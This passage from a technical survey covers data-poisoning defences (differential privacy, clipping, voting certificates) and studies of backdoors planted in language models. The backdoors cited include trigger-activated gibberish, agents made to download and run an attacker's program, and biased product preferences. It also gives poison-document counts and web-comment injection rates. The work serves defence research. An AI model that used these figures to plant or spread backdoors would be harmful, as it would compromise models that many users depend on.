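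When each example's gradient is clipped to norm $C$, replacing one example in a batch of $b$ can move the weights by at most $2\eta C/b$ at that step. But clipping doesn't stop an existing difference between two runs from growing, because even a tiny difference in the weights changes the gradients of all the clean examples. Clipping alone therefore gives only a very weak guarantee when training is unstable.

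Adding noise during training limits how much small differences between runs can grow. Suppose two runs have the same weights before a step in which their batches differ by one example. Without noise, the step takes them to two different points, but with noise, each run lands somewhere in a cloud of possible points, and the two clouds overlap almost completely. Everything afterwards depends only on where the run landed, so later steps cannot make the two runs easier to tell apart.

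In the two-valley example, moving the average $a$ from 0.000001 to −0.000001 sent training into the other valley. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to the weight at every step, the run ends up on the positive side with a probability of about 50.002% on the clean data and 49.998% on the poisoned data. Neither the adversary nor the developer now controls the outcome, because the photograph's label is a coin toss. Privacy limits how much poison can change the probability of each outcome, but it doesn't ensure that the correct outcome is likely.

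### Privacy for groups of examples

Changing $k$ examples is the same as making $k$ single changes in a row, and each one multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0$, which researchers call pure privacy, this gives

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the factor is about 2.7. If training on clean data produces a harmful model 1% of the time, ten poisoned examples can raise that to at most 2.7%. At $k = 100$ the factor is about 22,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful. For a 1% risk, the bound exceeds 100% at 47 examples.

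DP-SGD satisfies only the weaker form of differential privacy, with $\delta > 0$, because its noise is Gaussian. For $k$ changed examples, the extra terms add up to $\delta\,(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$. With $\delta = 0.00001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.00016 for ten examples and 2.1 for a hundred. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound for a hundred examples gives no information, even about outcomes that never occur on clean data.

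In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used group privacy to bound how much an attack can achieve. Suppose the attacker wants to minimize a non-negative quantity, such as the squared distance between the trained weights and the attacker's target weights. Under pure differential privacy, $k$ changes to the training data can reduce the average of this quantity by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so halving it at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes at least seven changes.

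They then attacked private linear models, using gradient descent to optimize the poisoned points. On a set of 317 points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's loss was 3.43 after ten changes and 1.20 when the attacker could change every point. The theorem allows a loss of practically zero in the second case. Ma and colleagues suggest that either the attack is too weak or the bound is too loose because it does not take into account how the victim learns. The noise probably explains part of the gap, since it scatters the trained weights around any target.

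*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the bound by analyzing DP-SGD directly instead of relying on a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair. It computes the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$ and treats each combination of additions and removals separately. The resulting certificate is the best possible among methods that ignore what the trained model computes. The paper also found that a 2023 analysis by Liu and others did not account for sensitivity growing with the number of poisoned examples, so certificates based on that analysis may overstate robustness.

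In these experiments, a step that includes each example with probability $\gamma$ behaved almost like one with ordinary Gaussian noise of size $\sigma/\gamma$. For two classes, $T$ steps and a winning class that gets a share $p$ of the predictions, this approximation certifies

$$R < \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\gamma\sqrt{T}}$$

additions or removals. Take CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, eight passes over the data, a share of 97.7% and $\sigma = 5$. The certificate is then about 70 examples, and four times as many passes would halve it. It grows in proportion to the noise, while the simple group bound gets worse exponentially with the number of examples.

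However, in a network with a million weights, the noise in this example has a typical length of $39C$ after averaging over the batch, while the average clipped gradient is at most $C$ long. Larger batches reduce the noise relative to the gradient. The developer also has to train many models to estimate $p$, and the guarantee covers their majority prediction, as with other forms of randomised smoothing. Private training can also introduce discriminatory effects, according to Sosnin and colleagues.

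### Private training against actual attacks

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately, at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy. They retrained classifiers with correctly labeled poisoned examples aimed at particular test inputs. The last column gives the accuracy lost as a share of the original accuracy.

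| Data and model | Poison | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, small network | One example | Clipping at 1.0 | 1.33% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | One example | None | 50% | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | One example | Clipping at 0.1 | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | One example | Clipping and noise of 0.4 | 21.21% | 15% |
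| Purchase records, logistic regression | Several examples | Clipping only | At least 94.67% | About 1% at 0.1 |
| Purchase records, logistic regression | Several examples | Clipping at 4.0 and noise of 0.4 | 7.14% | 74.8% |

Clipping works against a single poisoned example because that example's gradient tends to be much larger than a clean example's. Several poisoned examples can make up for the limit on gradient size if their gradients point in the same direction. On the purchase records, tighter clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43 but hardly lowered the attacks' success rate. Adding noise stopped most of these attacks but left the model nearly useless.

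Clipping cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1% when labels were flipped at random. It didn't help against the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, and one setting increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack places thousands of duplicate examples at a few points, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The later paper *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes the results of gradient shaping on backdoors as unpromising. It also reports Jagielski and Oprea's argument that DP-SGD's robustness may come from settings other than the noise. Clipping alone works against single examples, which supports their argument. A developer who sees an attack fail under DP-SGD therefore can't conclude that the privacy guarantee stopped it, since the guarantee may be vacuous at the privacy budget used.

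### Do stable training setups come with a guarantee?

Kwok and colleagues found in experiments that wider networks, longer warm-up and pretrained starting weights all made training less sensitive to its data, but such experiments don't prove an upper limit on sensitivity. Each measure does change some quantity used in proofs of such a limit, though usually not by enough to make the limit useful.

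Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, greatly tightens the worst-case bound on error growth, but the bound remains vacuous. For example, if curvature can reach 10 in size and the learning rate is fixed at 0.1, each step at most doubles an existing error. Over 5,000 steps, the error could grow by a factor with about 1,500 digits. Raising the learning rate gradually from 0 to 0.1 over the same steps reduces that factor to one with about 840 digits.

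Width makes the worst case easier to compute, but the worst case can still be harmful. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that one flipped label could lower the accuracy of a graph network by 50% on a small social network. Removing the nonlinear function made the network much more robust, although the same kind of wide-network analysis applies with or without it. The strong guarantees of Mohgaonkar and colleagues also depend on heavy regularisation and trusted features.

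Starting from pretrained weights is the most useful of these measures for a proof, because interval bounds have less time to widen during fine-tuning. However, the developer has to be able to trust those weights.

### Smoother training helps both sides

A high metasmoothness score gives no guarantee either. Suppose instead that a developer could prove a limit on how fast the harm's slope changes with the data. Let $J$ be the harm on clean data, $g$ the steepness of $J$ there and $H$ the limit on how fast that slope changes. If the adversary may move the data a distance $r$ in any direction, the worst case lies between

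$$J + gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J + gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2$$

An attacker who follows the metagradient is sure to achieve at least the lower figure, and the upper figure is a certificate. If the clean error is 8%, $gr$ is 10 percentage points and the curvature term is 2 points, the worst-case error is between 16% and 20%. If the curvature term is 50 points instead, the attacker is not guaranteed to do any damage, but the developer can only certify that the error is at most 68%.

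Smoothness thus narrows the gap between the harm an attack achieves and the proven upper bound, while the slope $g$ determines how large that harm is. In the extreme case of a strongly regularised wide network, the output is linear in the labels, so the obvious greedy attack is optimal and the certificate is exact. Smoothing makes a model safer only if it also keeps the slope low, as heavy regularisation and noise can do. The formula is of little use against an adversary who replaces images outright, because $r$ is then large and the curvature term dominates.

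The metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues reduced accuracy more in smoother training setups, but equally harmful datasets may have existed for the less smooth setups without the attack finding them. Their poison also worked when transferred to a standard network, which makes this explanation more likely.

To settle which effect is larger, researchers would need upper and lower bounds on the error that poisoning can cause in rough and smooth networks with the same clean accuracy and poisoning budget. Smoothing would have made the model safer if, for example, an attack raised the rough network's error to 22% and a proof limited the smooth network's to 20%. It would have made the model less safe if an attack raised the smooth network's error to 25% and a proof limited the rough network's to 20%, and the comparison would be inconclusive if the two ranges overlapped.

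The attacks on the rough network would have to include poison transferred from smoother copies and searches that use no gradients. Otherwise, the network would look safer than it is. Linear models would not work for this comparison because their loss does not have several valleys where training could end. It is probably best to start with networks of about 100 weights trained for a few steps, which MIBP-Cert can already bound, and to vary their architecture and output scale.

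## Language models: how little poison is enough, and what can be certified

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the open web. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred (preference learning). Pretraining text is the easiest training data to poison because anyone can publish a web page, but it also contains billions of clean tokens that might dilute the poison.

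### A few hundred documents

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using three seeds for each setting. Each model's training text had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The poison was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

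The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the clean text ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attack required a fixed share of the training data, and 250 documents were needed for 6 billion tokens, almost 11,000 would be needed for 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so the number needed could still vary between 100 and 250 from one model size to another.

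The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Their fitted curve puts a 50% success rate at about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, again for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

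### Why clean data do not dilute a backdoor

A model with two weights shows why the amount of clean data can matter so little. Let the output be $\theta x + \phi s$, where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient with respect to $\phi$ is the error times $s$, so it is zero on every clean example, however many there are. Suppose each poisoned example has $x = 0$, $s = 1$ and the label 1. With squared loss, one example per step and $\phi$ starting at 0, the weight after $m$ poisoned examples is

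$$\phi = 1 - (1-\eta)^m$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, $\phi$ reaches 0.63 after 100 poisoned examples and 0.92 after 250.

Training is stable in this model because nothing amplifies small differences. Removing one poisoned example changes $\phi$ by at most 0.01, and the order of the data makes no difference. The backdoor still forms because many examples push the same weight in the same direction.

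When Speck and Shepard changed one row of text once, the weights changed a lot, but the model did not retain what the text said. Backdoor poisoning has nearly the opposite effect, since the poisoned models learn the intended behaviour under different seeds and otherwise behave much like clean ones. Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the number needed. They suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive gradient steps.

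With a lower learning rate, the attack needs more poisoned examples but still works. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The attack also worked even though both fine-tuning experiments started from a pretrained network, which usually makes training much more stable.

The share of poison does matter when an adversary wants to make the model worse at everything, because clean examples then counteract the poisoned ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens. The relative rise in perplexity (which is higher the worse a model predicts text) on clean data was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model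 size and training time.

This is surprising, because they also proved that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum generally gives $a = 2$. The poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance from it, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues show that the exponent can differ from 2 if rare examples carry much of the information in the data. They solved this case exactly for a linear model, but this explanation remains a hypothesis for language models.

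### What survives later training

Most people use models that have been trained further on curated data, and this training might remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference learning.

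Three of the four attacks persisted through later training. One made the models write gibberish in up to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger. Another made them repeat private text from their prompts, and a third biased their comparisons of products and facts without needing a trigger. The fourth was meant to make them comply with harmful requests, but the models could not answer such requests coherently even before safety training, so later training did not cause the failure.

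The gibberish attack still clearly worked with 0.001% poison (a million tokens), but not with 100,000 tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens and 100 documents about 168,000. The threshold for this behaviour therefore seems similar in the two studies, although Souly and colleagues measured it before any later training.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models whose backdoor made them switch to German, training them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure almost eliminated it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have any like them. Continued pretraining on clean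 text weakened the Pythia backdoor only slowly.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the adversary's choice. The table shows how often the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt, with 0.1% poison and the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

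| Weights | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that the adversary must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, 93% of prompts would succeed at least once. But for an agent that handles many requests, one success may be enough.

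A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command for 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and another with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so the exact figures are mostly noise. The effect is probably real, though, because clean models never ran the command. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish reliably. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining.

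The attack rarely worked until clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation, so testing the pretrained model would have missed much of the problem. This is a practical example of what Bakman and colleagues proved in general, that a model's current answers do not determine how it will behave after an update.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poison that favoured one company over a competitor. At a concentration of 0.1%, it raised the pretrained models' preference for that company by about 19 percentage points at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. These results may differ from those of Hu and colleagues because ordinary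 conversations can weaken a general preference but rarely contradict a rule about a trigger. The two studies also overlap only in a narrow range of model sizes, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size for most of their attacks.

Poison also has to get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to place a comment on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. About 3.4% of pages accept comments, 72% of comments survive the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those pass the filters, so 250 poisoned pages would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, so the gibberish attack, which needs the fewest poisoned documents of any known attack, may also be one of the easiest to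 filter out.

### Poisoned preferences

Preference data often come from hired workers, and an adversary could join them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models after DPO on poisoned data. In one test, they altered 3% of a public set of preference pairs to make models mention a particular company or political topic when a trigger was present. The poison raised the rate of mentions, averaged over four such targets, by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model.

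Model size didn't explain the differences. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion weights, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger, and some also reacted to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned examples and their effect. Within one dataset, the share and number of poisoned examples rise together, so we can't tell from this relation which of them matters.

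### Certifying a sentence instead of a label

Models trained on separate parts of the data can produce text as well as labels by voting on each next token. But the winning token becomes part of the input for the next vote, so a certificate for the fifth token holds only if the first four stay the same. If an adversary can change the second token, the models vote on the fifth with a different input, and the original vote count no longer applies.

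Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify a response from its first token onwards. If altering the first, second and third tokens would take at least 8, 5 and 9 changes to the data respectively, an adversary who makes fewer than 5 changes cannot alter any of them. The first token stays the same, so the vote on the second token follows the same text, and likewise for the third.

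They call this property stability, and it is often stricter than necessary for text. If poison makes an assistant begin with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", stability fails but nobody is harmed. Validity means that the adversary cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as a payment to the wrong account.

Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes the smallest number of changes that could force a chosen token. Like other voting certificates, it lets each changed example control one vote. Suppose that 100 models vote on an agent's next action:

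| Action | Original votes | After 3 changes | After 19 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | 45 | 42 | 33 |
| Ask the user | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Send a payment | 15 | 15 | 34 |

Three changes are enough to alter the agent's action, but forcing a payment takes 19. The adversary first takes five votes from the leader, which brings it level with the second action, and then takes votes from both. In general, if the target $t$ starts with $v_t$ votes and every other token $c$ has $V_c$, the adversary needs the smallest $r$ for which

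$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\{0,\; V_c - (v_t + r - 1)\} \;\le\; r$$

The left side counts the votes that the other tokens must lose for the target to win outright.

For this example, the formula that Ghitu and Wicker print returns 34, the target's final number of votes, instead of 19. The two numbers agree only if the target starts with no votes. Otherwise the printed formula overstates the budget and is unsound.

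To certify against a harmful phrase, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each token, assuming the model has already written the words before it. Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest result. This is cautious, because an adversary has to force every token and therefore needs at least the budget for the hardest one. But the certificate covers only that exact phrase at that point in the response, and an adversary might accept a paraphrase. The method suits tool calls better, because a developer can list all the calls an agent could make.

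Each model can also generate several tokens independently before they all vote on the whole phrase. This takes fewer rounds of voting, but small differences in wording split the vote, and the guarantees can weaken.

### Certified budgets and their costs

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights, on each part. By vote, the copies chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker report that for the median request, an adversary would have to poison 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different valid call.

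That is almost the maximum possible with 500 voters and would require nearly all of them to agree on the median request. They might, since they all start from the same pretrained model. But the printed formula also gives about 250 whenever two calls share almost all the votes. For a split of 300 to 200, it gives 250, although 51 changes are enough to reverse the result. Unless the experiments used a corrected version, the reported budget could be much too high.

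Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but needs far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the reported median budget to 163.

For preference learning, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts of the dataset that Fu and colleagues had poisoned for their test of unwanted mentions. The table gives the share of prompts with a certified first token.

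| Model | Cannot change, 5 poisoned examples | Cannot change, 9 | Cannot become the harmful token, 5 | Cannot become the harmful token, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70% | 46% | 99% | 55% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45% | 10% | 99% | 26% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67% | 23% | 96% | 39% |

Holding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised certified stability against nine poisoned examples to between 42% and 62%. Even then, on average only about the first eight tokens of a response were stable against one poisoned example, and only about the first token against nine.

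Ghitu and Wicker report much higher validity, 93–99% at nine examples, when the adversary must use one poisoned dataset against 100 prompts at once. However, their optimisation problem as printed lets the adversary exploit only models that already vote for the harmful token, the opposite of what their explanation describes, so these figures need checking against the code.

The ensembles also did well in an ordinary attack test. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack of Fu and colleagues succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.7% on the ensembles. No certificate applied, because every part of the data almost certainly contained poison. But each voter trained for only a twentieth as many steps, and on correspondingly less poison. If a backdoor takes tens or hundreds of examples to learn, splitting the data can leave each model with too few. The assumption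 that one poisoned example controls a voter is then very pessimistic, though nobody has turned this into a proof.

### Attack counts against certified counts

The public preference dataset contains about 160,000 pairs, so 3% is roughly 4,800. With that conversion, the results can stand side by side.

| Stage and behaviour | Models | Poison that worked in an attack | Poison certified as harmless |
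|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gibberish | 0.6–13 billion weights | 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | None |
| Pretraining, running a command after later training | 4 billion | 2,500 documents for 1.4% of prompts (Hu and colleagues) | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo attacked; 1 billion certified | 50–90 examples for a change of language (Souly and colleagues) | 249 examples for the median tool call, as reported (Ghitu and Wicker) |
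| Preference learning | 0.5–32 billion attacked; 1–4 billion certified | About 4,800 pairs, with very uneven success (Fu and colleagues) | 9 pairs, for some first tokens (Ghitu and Wicker) |

Supervised fine-tuning is the only stage where the certified number of poisoned examples exceeds a number known to work in an attack, but the two figures come from different models and tasks, and the certified one is in doubt. In preference learning, the certified number is about 500 times smaller than the number used in the attack, but Fu and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of pairs that would work. The certificates also apply to a committee of models, while the attacks targeted single models.

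The similarity between 250 documents and 249 examples is a coincidence, because the certificate covers only training after pretraining. All 500 voters share one pretrained model, so a backdoor in it could control every vote. Certifying pretraining against 250 added documents would take more than 500 separately pretrained models that all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with at most about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, compared with 13 billion for a model trained on all the tokens.

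No one has extended these certificates to reinforcement learning either, where a model trains partly on its own output. Poison from an earlier stage can influence that output, and so the new training data, even if the developer wrote every task. The certificates also take as given the output of the filters that select web text, the models that rewrite it, and the models that score answers during later training, although these are usually trained too. A developer can therefore certify at most the last fine-tuning steps of a large model, and only by assuming that everything before them was clean.
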